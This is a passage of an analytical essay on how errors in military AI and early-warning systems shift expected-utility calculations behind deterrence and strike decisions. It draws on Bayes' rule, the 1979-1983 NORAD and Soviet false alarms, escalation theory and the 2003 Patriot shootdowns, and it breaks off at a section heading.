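# How errors in military AI change the calculations behind deterrence and war

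## Expected utility in decisions to strike, and where machine error enters

Governments decide whether to attack, retaliate or hold back without knowing what will follow. One standard way to analyse such choices is to compare the expected utility of each action, which is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A leader who reasons this way picks the action with the highest total. Militaries now get many of the estimates in that sum from automated systems, including artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn patterns from data. A wrong estimate changes the total, which can turn a decision to wait into a decision to strike, or the reverse.

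The US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, is the most prominent example in 2026. It combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up their targeting. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that the number of Maven users grew from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 by September. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Logistics staff also use AI. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, described specialists building tools beside the people who ran military transport during the same war.

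Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that gives assessments or recommendations to a human decision-maker. Several countries now use such systems in operations (Global Challenges Foundation, 2025). Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover them, even when they recommend targets or rank courses of action. Nuclear forces have contained a good deal of automation since the 1960s, but Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, judges that machine learning arrived there too recently for any empirical conclusions. France, China, Britain and the United States have all said they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons.

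### To strike or to wait

Suppose a warning system reports an incoming attack, and a leader can either strike now or wait. The report may be true or false, so there are four possible outcomes. Each entry in the table is the loss from that choice compared with the better choice in the same column.

| | The threat is real | There is no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | 0 | C |
| Wait | B | 0 |

B is the loss that the state avoids by acting on a real threat. C is the loss that it causes by acting on a false one, for instance a war that nobody needed to fight. Let p be the probability that the threat is real. Waiting then has an expected loss of p × B, and striking has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. Striking is the better choice when

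p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, and so

p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of a real threat above which acting has higher expected utility than waiting. If B = 1 and C = 9, to use invented numbers, the threshold is 9/10, so the leader should strike only when more than 90% sure the threat is real. If the two values were swapped, the leader should strike when more than 10% sure. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so making both ten times as large would not change the threshold.

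For a nuclear power, B depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state with this capability can wait when a warning is ambiguous, because enough of its weapons will survive if the warning turns out to be true, while a state without it has much more to lose by waiting. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study of escalation by Forrest Morgan and colleagues for the US Air Force, describes the "use-or-lose" pressure on new nuclear powers in this position. Horowitz expects that, other things being equal, states with more confidence in their second strike will be less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in nuclear forces. If that is right, the states most tempted to automate are also the ones where a machine's mistake is most dangerous, because their thresholds for striking are low.

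According to RAND, a state deters an enemy by convincing it that it would lose more than it gained by acting. Suppose an attacker expects a gain G and believes that retaliation will come with probability r and do harm R. The attack is worthwhile only when G > r × R. With invented values of 10 for G and 100 for R, a 10% chance of retaliation is enough to cancel the gain. Defences can also deter by making the attack likely to fail, which lowers G. Morgan and colleagues think threats of punishment are more reliable when backed by such defences, because an enemy with a great deal at stake will tolerate more punishment and may doubt that the threat is serious. The attacker estimates all three quantities itself, so even a strong arsenal may fail to deter a government whose analysts or software put r close to zero.

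### From an alarm to a probability

The threshold settles how sure a leader has to be. How sure an alarm should make that leader is a separate matter, and Bayes' rule answers it. The rule starts from the prior, the probability given to a claim before taking a new piece of evidence into account, and yields the posterior, the probability afterwards. In plain words, evidence should raise belief in a claim to the extent that the evidence is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. With the vertical bar standing for "given", the formula is

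P(threat | alarm) = P(alarm | threat) × P(threat) / [P(alarm | threat) × P(threat) + P(alarm | no threat) × P(no threat)]

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a real attack is under way in 1 of every 1,000 situations the system examines. The system sounds its alarm in 99% of real attacks and in 1% of situations without one. Out of 100,000 situations, 100 contain an attack and produce 99 alarms, while the other 99,900 produce 999 false alarms. So 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are genuine. An alarm raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 9%, but the leader with a threshold of 0.9 should still wait. Officers faced a problem of this kind in the nuclear false alarms of 1979 to 1983.

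The calculation is quicker in odds. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of an alarm given a threat divided by the chance of an alarm given none. In the example, this is 1/999 × 99, or about 1 to 10. The condition for striking also simplifies to the prior odds times the likelihood ratio exceeding C/B.

A second alarm from an independent sensor of the same quality multiplies the odds by another 99, to nearly 10 to 1. That is a probability of 91%, which just clears the threshold. But if the two sensors share software or training data, whatever fools one will tend to fool the other. Analysts call these mistakes correlated errors. In the extreme case, where the second sensor repeats every output of the first, its alarm adds no information and the probability is still 9%. A leader who counts that alarm as new evidence will strike at about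 a tenth of the required probability.

### Five places where errors get in

A machine's mistake can affect the belief that a threat exists, the estimate of how a war would go, the forecast of the other side's response, the values the system uses, or how the decision is carried out.

Errors of belief are the most familiar kind. They include false alarms, missed attacks (failures to report a real attack or threat), and misidentifications, in which a system assigns a real object or event to the wrong actor or class. A less visible one is a mistaken belief about the system's own reliability. Horowitz observes that developers would have to train a missile-warning algorithm on simulated attacks, since no large set of real ones exists. Outside its training conditions, a model's performance can fall without warning while its outputs stay confident, according to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026).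 If tests put the false-alarm rate of the invented warning system described earlier at 1 in 10,000, but the true rate in the field is 1 in 100, a leader who correctly applies Bayes' rule to the tested rate will strike believing the probability of a real attack is 91%, when it is actually 9%.

Users can also underrate a technology's performance, which Horowitz calls a "trust gap", and a leader who does so may dismiss a genuine warning. Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Its effect on soldiers is hard to judge because, as *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) notes, there is little behavioural research on it in military settings.

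Estimates of how a war would go feed into B and C. Software that underestimates the civilian deaths from a strike, a failure that Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry about, makes C look smaller and lowers the threshold, even if every sensor works perfectly. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) argues that scholars now mostly understand war as a failure of bargaining, so forecasts of victory also matter before any shooting starts.

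Forecasting the other side's response is harder, because the other side is also making forecasts. The economists Baliga and Sjostrom describe how a state that wants only security may attack because it fears its opponent will strike first. A system that misclassifies defensive preparations as offensive can create an unfounded fear of this kind, and the precautions that follow may then frighten the opponent.

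The values a system assigns to outcomes are easy to overlook as a source of error because they look like settings. *The Prompt War* (2025) tried to measure the values that language models already have. The experiment gave 640 scenarios for a military intervention to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ran each scenario 100 times, and varied several features at once to measure each one's effect on the decision. High domestic support and a high probability of success had the largest effect in favor of intervening. International condemnation, military deaths, civilian deaths and economic damage had about half as much effect. The results suggest that a government consulting such a model gets weights it never chose, though they do not prove the weights are wrong, because there is no agreed way to weigh civilian deaths against domestic support. In the strike-or-wait example, a system that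 gave C half its proper weight would set the threshold at 4.5/5.5, or 82%, instead of the leader's 90%, and better sensors would not correct the error.

Finally, even when a leader chooses well, there can be an execution error, which is an action that differs from the one chosen, such as a strike on the wrong target. Horowitz raises a version of this worry about uncrewed aircraft or submarines with nuclear weapons, which would have nobody on board to make a judgement call if something went wrong in a crisis.

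### Error rates and harm

Accuracy is a poor guide to how much harm these systems' errors do. A warning system that never sounded an alarm would be right on every day without an attack, which for nuclear weapons means nearly every day on record, but it would be useless. An assessment therefore needs separate estimates of how often false alarms and missed attacks occur and how much harm each does. Making the alarm less sensitive usually reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks.

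Errors vary enormously in how much harm they do. Horowitz compares a calculator that diners use to split a restaurant bill with an algorithm that detects missile launches. Overconfidence in the calculator does little harm, but the same overconfidence in the algorithm could be disastrous.

Even a small chance of error per decision becomes a large one over many decisions. If each decision has a 0.1% chance of error and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 decisions is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Maven's reported 13,000 targets in 38 days come to about 340 a day, or 1,000 in about three days. The 0.1% rate is hypothetical, not an estimate of Maven's performance, but at that rate 13,000 targets would include about 13 mistakes.

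When errors are correlated, the average number of mistakes stays the same, but they come in clusters. A system can go a long time without any, and then one bad database or faulty update causes many at once. A long clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

None of this shows that people would do better. Horowitz points out that tired, angry or undertrained humans make fatal mistakes in war, and that algorithms might reduce them. Faster detection of a launch could also give a leader more time to think. A fair assessment would compare the expected harm with and without the machine, but for nuclear warning nobody has the data to do that well.

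### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

Morgan and colleagues at RAND define escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds are political lines, such as an attack on an enemy's homeland, and are unrelated to the action threshold. Escalation is accidental when it results from an event that nobody in authority intended, such as a pilot bombing the wrong target. It is inadvertent when a side acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on the other side. It is deliberate when a side knowingly crosses a threshold to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a signal.

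Hoffman and Kim's brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes how AI failure can lead to each kind of escalation. An offensive operation that uses AI, or that interferes with an adversary's AI, may cause unforeseen failures that result in accidental escalation. The leader's threshold cannot prevent this, because no leader chose to escalate.

An AI system that is insecure, badly trained or applied to the wrong kind of problem can lead to inadvertent escalation by giving leaders bad information. The leader still makes the decision, but bases it on a wrong probability or forecast. Hoffman and Kim would therefore restrict AI to narrow questions that suit it and leave people to interpret an adversary's intent.

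Deliberate escalation can happen even if the AI has given no wrong answers. If a government discovers that someone has compromised one of its AI systems, it can no longer be sure that its critical forces will work or survive. If war also seems close, it may decide to strike while it can. In the strike-or-wait example, the discovery raises B and leaves p unchanged. If B rises from 1 to 9 while C stays at 9 (these numbers are again invented), the threshold for striking falls from 90% to 50%.

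The three kinds of escalation overlap in practice. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, describes a state that deliberately uses nuclear weapons because of a false alarm. The labels are still useful because the remedies differ. Morgan and colleagues recommend deterrence against deliberate escalation, clearer statements of where each side's lines are against inadvertent escalation, and training, discipline and good rules of engagement against accidents.

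Hoffman and Kim find the same dilemma in all three routes. Leaders turn to AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy, but relying on it creates new uncertainty about when the AI will fail. Technical fixes offer limited help because methods that make a system more robust tend to reduce its performance in other ways.

### Do leaders calculate like this?

The best-known attempt to explain real wars by expected utility is *The War Trap* (1981), by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita. In simplified form, the expected utility of starting a war is

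P × (value of winning) + (1 − P) × (value of losing)

where P is the probability of winning and the value of losing is negative. Bueno de Mesquita estimated these quantities from crude measurements. A country's fuel use served as a sign of its power, and the similarity of two countries' alliances as a sign of how far their interests agreed. A summary on the forum LessWrong, *War what is it good for*, reports that in wars of the past 200 years the side with positive expected utility was the initiator about 85% of the time.

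That figure covers only pairs of countries already at war, so it isn't the probability that a pair with positive expected utility will go to war, which by Bayes' rule also depends on how rare war is. According to the same summary, 68% of random pairs have a negative expected utility of fighting. That leaves nearly a third with a positive one, and one commenter objected that almost none of those are at war. At most, positive expected utility seems to be a condition for starting a war, and it only weakly predicts that one will start.

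Other critics challenged the theory itself. In *War and Expected-Utility Theory*, Wagner (1984) argued that the theory does not follow from its own assumptions. Bueno de Mesquita conceded several deficiencies and added attitudes to risk in *The War Trap Revisited* (1985). The political science blog Duck of Minerva reports that when Bennett and Stam compared the major explanations of war, other variables outperformed a later version of the theory.

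The broader objection is that leaders do not think this way. They misperceive, act under stress, and answer to factions at home whose interests differ from the country's. Johnson calls deterrence theory's assumption of rational actors "questionable", and the history of crises offers plenty of support. Walt (1999) recorded the complaint that rational-choice theory had yielded few important new hypotheses or well-verified predictions. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow replied to Walt by defending formal models, arguing that logical consistency is the first test of any theory, necessary but not sufficient.

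The expected utility model is probably wrong much of the time about how leaders think, but it can still serve the more modest purpose of studying machine error. A president who does no calculation still has some degree of belief that the missiles are real, and some sense of how bad a mistake in either direction would be. These are the inputs that matter in the formula, and analysts can use it to work out how far an error in each could move the decision. The case for using the model is stronger still for machines, because an engineer has to set the threshold at which a warning system sounds its alarm. Any threshold trades false alarms against missed attacks at some rate, even if no one has considered what that rate should be.

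## False alarms of nuclear attack, 1979 to 1983

Between October 1979 and September 1983, American and Soviet warning systems falsely reported several nuclear attacks. None of these systems used machine learning, but the incidents are among the best evidence of how officers behave when a computer reports incoming missiles and which checks expose the mistake.

American warnings came from the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its computers combined data from satellites and radars and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command center, a backup in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. These posts also had a direct feed from the sensors that detected submarine-launched missiles, so their officers could compare that feed with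 NORAD's results.

Officers assessed possible attacks in three levels of conference call, according to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents. Missile display conferences were routine, with 1,500 to 2,000 held each year. A threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders and set off precautions, such as launching airborne command posts. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but none is known to have taken place.

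GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, lists five threat assessment conferences in the eight months from October 1979. Two resulted from misidentified rockets or missiles, and the other three involved no missile or rocket. On 3 October 1979 a radar picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit and generated a false launch report. Colonel William Odom, an aide to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, took the call at four in the morning. It made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles for troop training, and one seemed to be heading for the United States.

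### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live warning display. The press reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that tests could not reproduce the exact failure. The cause might have been human error, computer error or both. NORAD then moved its software testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million.

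The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later the secretary of defense. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning President Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated the calls to November 1979, but the 2023 reconstruction links them to 3 June 1980. The June date seems more likely because that alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington and involved similar numbers of missiles.

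Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev read about the November alarm and wrote secretly to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Pentagon drafted a dismissive reply. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, found the reply insulting and was disturbed by officials' complacency about false alerts.

### The chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent its command posts a message giving the number of incoming missiles, partly to check that the lines worked. The digits were normally all zeros. In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of them with twos.

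At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first reading, the duty controller ordered bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start their engines. NORAD reported at 2:28 that no sensor had detected anything, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. False readings kept appearing, and at one point a display showed 220 missiles that "had already impacted", though nothing had exploded.

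By then the officers at every command post were convinced the data were wrong. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer called a display conference at 2:39 and raised it to a threat assessment conference at 2:49. This triggered the launch of the Pacific Command's airborne command post. NORAD gave its formal "no" at 2:54, and the alert ended at 2:58, 33 minutes after it began.

A Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater said the upgrade was meant to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* rejects this explanation as too generous, which seems right. The officers had direct sensor data showing no attack, and NORAD had already told them more than once that there was none. Their checklists had no entry for what to do when nobody trusted the display.

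Three days later NORAD put its computers back in the same configuration to reproduce the error, and the error returned. SAC again ordered its crews to start their engines and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the display conference had ended. GAO counts a threat assessment conference that day too, apparently by mistake. There had been an earlier hint of the problem on 28 May, when two command posts briefly displayed 2,020 and 9,000 missiles, but officers had treated this as a random failure.

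Comparing the display with the sensors exposed the false alarm in June. NORAD then added similar checks, including software to verify that each outgoing message matched its input and a screen showing what the other posts were receiving. It also changed the line test so that it no longer looked like a warning of attack.

Officials disagreed about how close these alarms had come to disaster. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that more false alerts were possible but "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible step. GAO testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape let officials avoid asking whether the command system was badly designed.

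### Petrov and the Oko satellites

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko satellites indicated a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. The duty officer at the control center near Moscow was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. Relations between the superpowers were very poor. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

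Petrov reported a false alarm. The think tank Chatham House has pieced together how he reached that decision, mainly from his own interviews. Readings from other satellites matched the warning, and the console gave it the highest level of reliability. The rating made Petrov suspicious, because the system should not have been able to reach that level in the conditions. Bad weather prevented a visual check, and radar had not confirmed the warning. Petrov also thought that the United States would not begin a war with five missiles from a single base. He was an engineer who had spent weeks debugging the main computer, so he knew how unreliable the system was.

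Sunlight reflecting off clouds caused the false alarm. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun could line up with a satellite and the American missile fields so that the clouds acted as mirrors. A technical analysis on armscontrol.ru proposes that this caused the sudden bright signal. The next year the Soviet Union apparently added a backup satellite with a different view.

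Accounts differ on Petrov's role. In some, he decided whether the warning went any further. In others, the system may have sent it to the General Staff automatically, leaving him to advise on whether it was real. Petrov later put the odds at "50/50", though he is often described as certain that the alarm was false. The most uncertain part is what would have happened if he had decided differently. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, writes that Petrov "saved the world", but the evidence does not establish that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war. His supervisors, the General Staff and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, all stood between the control center and a launch, and nobody knows what they would have done. Chatham House also reports that Soviet policy was probably to launch under attack, not merely on warning. A confirmation from Petrov might have led to a preliminary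 command that prepared the system for a launch order.

### The same alarm in peacetime and in a crisis

A worked example shows why the political situation matters as much as the machine. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.01% of the periods in which there is no attack. In peacetime, the prior probability of an attack in a given period is one in a million. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an attack after an alarm is

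0.99 × 0.000001 / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. In a severe crisis the prior might be one in a hundred. Then the same alarm gives

0.99 × 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.0001 × 0.99) ≈ 0.990

or about 99%. The likelihood ratio is 9,900 in both cases, so the entire difference comes from the prior.

The leader in the earlier example, whose action threshold was 90%, waits after every false alarm in peacetime, so the machine's errors do little harm. In the crisis, the same leader strikes after every false alarm, so a single error is enough to start a war even though the machine's error rate hasn't changed.

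The leader's case for striking is that 99% of alarms in such a crisis would be real, but that figure holds only if the prior is right, and the prior is a frightened government's guess. If the true chance of an attack were one in 10,000, the alarm would have only about a 50% chance of being real. No Cold War crisis ended in a nuclear attack, so any alarm during one of them would have been false.

The false-alarm rate may be wrong too. Excluding the disputed conference of 6 June, GAO's list has four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. If each counts as a false alarm and each day as one period, the rate is 4 in 731, or 0.55%, 55 times the invented rate. An alarm in the crisis would then mean about a 65% chance of attack, well below the leader's threshold.

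A secure second-strike capability protects against all these errors by raising the threshold, C / (B + C), which is how probable a real attack must be to justify a strike. Launching on warning mainly saves the state's own missiles in their silos, since it does not stop the incoming ones, and saving them matters much less if enough submarines will survive anyway. Suppose this cuts B, the benefit of acting on a real attack, from 1 to 0.05, while C, the harm from acting on a false one, stays at 9. The threshold then rises from 90% to 99.4%, and even the alarm in the crisis is not quite enough to justify a strike.

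The threshold for a precaution is much lower than for a nuclear launch, because a mistaken precaution does little harm. If starting the bombers' engines had a B of 1 and a C of 0.001, the threshold would be about 0.1%, and the 1% chance of an attack after a peacetime alarm would exceed it. This makes SAC's first reaction on 3 June reasonable. The same reaction on 6 June is harder to defend, because everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors.

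Sensible precautions can also alarm the other side and lead to inadvertent escalation. In 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and put their own forces on alert in response. An official would not rule out such a chain reaction, and hoped that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

### Two kinds of sensor

The usual protection against a false alarm is to require confirmation from a second sensor that works on a different physical principle. Infrared satellites detect the hot gases from a missile's engine, while ground radars detect the missile itself. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm in the satellites but not in the radars. In Petrov's case, the readings from other satellites matched the original warning, but those satellites used the same kind of sensor.

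The next table applies this to the invented system, assuming that the second sensor is as good as the first and that their errors are independent.

| Evidence | Probability of attack in peacetime | Probability of attack in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% | 99% |
| One alarm, second sensor silent | 0.01% | 50% |
| Two alarms | 99% | 99.9999% |

A real attack would set off the second sensor 99% of the time, so its silence is strong evidence against an attack. In the crisis, that silence lowers the probability of an attack from 99% to 50%, which happens to be the figure Petrov remembered. The table also shows that one alarm in the crisis is as convincing as two in peacetime.

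Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”*, cite the nuclear command expert Bruce Blair, who found that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence. Any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, intelligence would already point to a possible attack, so a false alarm from satellites or radars alone could produce a high-confidence warning.

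NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable its sensors, and in a nuclear crisis it would have treated an unexplained outage as a sign of attack. A broken radar could then have seemed to confirm a false alarm from a satellite. Requiring two sensors to agree therefore gave the least protection during a crisis, when a false alarm would have been most dangerous.

### When to issue a warning

Before a leader can weigh an alarm, someone has to decide whether to pass it on. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) modelled this decision for an intelligence analyst who can alert a leader now or wait for more information.

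The analyst begins with probabilities for the enemy's intentions and capabilities. The crisis moves through a series of states, such as the positions of an enemy fleet, and the probability of moving from one state to the next depends on the enemy's intentions. The analyst cannot see the true state and uses Bayes' rule to infer it from imperfect signals. The analyst also uses each signal to revise the estimate of how reliable its source is, and counts sources that depend on each other as one to guard against correlated errors. The result is a probability that the attack will arrive in each future period.

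An alert has a fixed cost q, such as lost training time when a fleet leaves port. A missed or late alert has a failure cost v. The response needs a minimum lead time L, so an alert is late if the attack arrives less than L periods afterwards. Costs in the future count for less, at a discount rate α. For a leader who is neutral about risk, the expected cost of an alert at time t is

q / (1 + α)^t + the sum, for τ from t to t + L, of P(attack arrives at τ) × v / (1 + α)^τ

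The first part falls as the analyst waits, because the losses from the alert come later. The second part can rise sharply if waiting leaves too little time to respond. The analyst compares the expected losses from alerting now and at each later date, and issues the alert if alerting now has the lowest expected loss. Otherwise the analyst waits for the next signal and repeats the calculation.

Blum and Paté-Cornell illustrated the model with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. US intelligence last located the Japanese carriers in home waters on 26 November, and then heard nothing. Analysts took the silence to mean that the carriers had not moved. In the model, silence is evidence of where the carriers were, because it is less likely near the Mandate Islands in the Pacific, where radio chatter was normal, than in home waters or on the open ocean. Each day of silence makes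 an attack on Manila look less imminent and an attack on Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor is, more likely.

With these inputs, the best date for an Oahu alert was 2 December, five days before the attack, although the modelled probability of an attack on Oahu within a week was still only 2.5% on 6 December. The alert came so early because Blum and Paté-Cornell rated a missed attack as 100,000 times as harmful as an alert. Ignoring discounting, a one-in-100,000 chance of an attack within the lead time is then enough to justify an alert. They found no record of how American commanders valued these outcomes, so they chose the values from their own sense of history. The result was particularly sensitive to the harm assigned to a missed attack. It illustrates the method, but is weak evidence that an analyst in 1941 would have given the warning.

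A more basic problem with applying the model to the alarms of 1979 to 1983 is that it assumes the attack will come eventually, so that "no alert is ever truly false in this model, only premature!" That was plausible in late 1941, when American officials considered war with Japan inevitable, but in 1980 no attack was coming. The model also assumes that responding to an alert causes only a limited loss, which is true of sending a fleet to sea or starting an engine but not of launching a missile. For nuclear warning, it is more useful for deciding when to wake the president than for deciding what the president should do.

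### Estimates of accidental nuclear war

A few researchers have tried to calculate how likely a false alarm is to cause a nuclear war. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled the sequence from alarm to launch and concluded that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted a policy of launching on warning. They also saw evidence that both superpowers expected to need this policy in a serious crisis. Assuming the policy was in place, they used NORAD's data on false alarms to estimate a roughly 50% chance that a lengthy crisis would include a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

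The estimated 50% chance of nuclear war applies only to a long crisis in which both sides are ready to launch on warning, not to an ordinary year. The main historical example is the Cuban missile crisis, when US forces spent 30 days on heightened alert, so there is little to test the estimate against.

Barrett and colleagues built a more detailed model of accidental launch by the United States or Russia. It calculates the yearly risk by multiplying the yearly rate of serious false alarms by the probability that leaders would launch in response, with separate estimates for calm periods and crises. In the main version, an accidental launch is possible in both, while in an alternative version it is possible only in a crisis. The model treats an alarm that officers cannot resolve in time as a sign of attack only during a crisis.

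The time available depends heavily on the kind of missile. In the model, an American leader who wants to launch before the first warhead lands has 15 to 25.5 minutes if the attack comes from land-based missiles and 0 to 5.5 minutes if it comes from submarines. For a Russian leader facing missiles from nearby submarines, the most likely time is effectively zero.

The probability of a launch is much harder to estimate. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues found one relevant case, in 1995, when Russian leaders did not launch in response to a Norwegian research rocket. They first treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on this case, which gives an average launch probability of one third. For crises, they found no cases and left every value equally likely, which gives an average of one half. These averages mostly reflect a lack of data. If leaders are very reluctant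 to launch, the model greatly overestimates the risk.

The two studies are also not fully independent, because Barrett and colleagues took their decision times, and part of their estimate of how long alarms take to resolve, from Wallace and colleagues. Agreement between the studies would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones. Their more robust finding is that when there are only a few minutes to decide, how quickly officers can dismiss a false alarm matters as much as how often one occurs.

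### What machine learning changes

Machine learning could help with both. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses speed, shape and altitude to tell missiles from other objects, and it might have correctly identified the falling rocket body of October 1979. Other software could compare the infrared signal of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or flag unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. Messmer argues that faster analysis could also give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis.

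Software that looks for unusual sensor readings would have missed some of the earlier failures. In June 1980 the sensors were working properly, and the fault was a chip in the communications system between NORAD and the other command posts.

A lower false-alarm rate gives leaders fewer false alarms but more reason to believe each one. If machine learning cut the rate in the invented system from 0.01% to 0.001%, there would be a tenth as many false alarms, but the chance that a peacetime alarm meant a real attack would rise from 1% to 9%. For an alarm in the crisis, the chance would be 99.9%.

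Nobody can measure such a low rate well when the only attacks available for training and testing are simulated. In November 1979, a simulated attack entered the live system and caused an alarm. A model trained on simulated attacks might well have classified it as a clear example of a real attack. Messmer adds that data from peacetime or other kinds of crisis may be a poor guide to a nuclear crisis, so a model could miss or misread the signals during one.

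The errors so far have been accidents, but an adversary can also cause them on purpose. Horowitz warns that hackers or spoofed signals could deceive a warning algorithm. If one attacker can fool the models behind both the satellites and the radars, the two alarms are no longer independent, and the 99% in the table's peacetime column is badly wrong.

Deception can also change the prior. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes how fabricated audio or video of a leader could distort the intelligence that governments use to judge whether an attack is coming. In the invented example, raising the prior from one in a million to one in a hundred changed the probability that an alarm was real more than any plausible sensor fault would. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, also worries about AI that could reliably find submarines and mobile missile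 launchers. Such AI would weaken confidence in a second strike, raise B and lower the threshold for acting on an alarm.

The most common answer to these risks is to keep a person in charge, with Petrov as the usual example. Horowitz notes that governments might reduce the number of watch officers if they came to trust the algorithm. Even if they did not, the June 1980 alarms show that officers may keep following procedures long after they stop believing the display. Those officers could at least phone NORAD and ask what the sensors were detecting. If a neural network reported an attack, the people at NORAD might not know why. Automation bias would make the report even harder to challenge.

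In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for all nuclear-armed states to carry out a new generation of fail-safe reviews. These are regular, independent examinations of how a country could use nuclear weapons by accident, through misjudgment or without authority. The new reviews would also cover AI, including its use in intelligence analysis, targeting and other systems outside nuclear command. Earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that either assumption still holds.

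The American record supports looking beyond the warning computers. The faults arose in ordinary supporting work, a software test in November 1979 and a line check in June 1980, and NORAD fixed each only after an alert. A review would have to find such faults in advance, which GAO thought was possible only up to a point. It judged those two failures preventable but expected radars to keep producing occasional false launch reports, because nobody can design a system that covers every exception.

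## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the limits of human checking

People caught the computers' mistakes before anyone fired during the false alarms of 1979 to 1983, but not during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Crews of the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 within two weeks, killing three aircrew.

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky and its computer classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, the Army psychologist Hawley (2017) recounted how engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles designed to operate at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and objects are easier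 to mistake for one another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage every step, and the guidance changed afterwards. Hawley warned in a 1992 working paper that the Army was likely to run into problems, but his warning had no effect.

In 2003 the Patriot batteries were deployed to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had no role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

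### The Tornado

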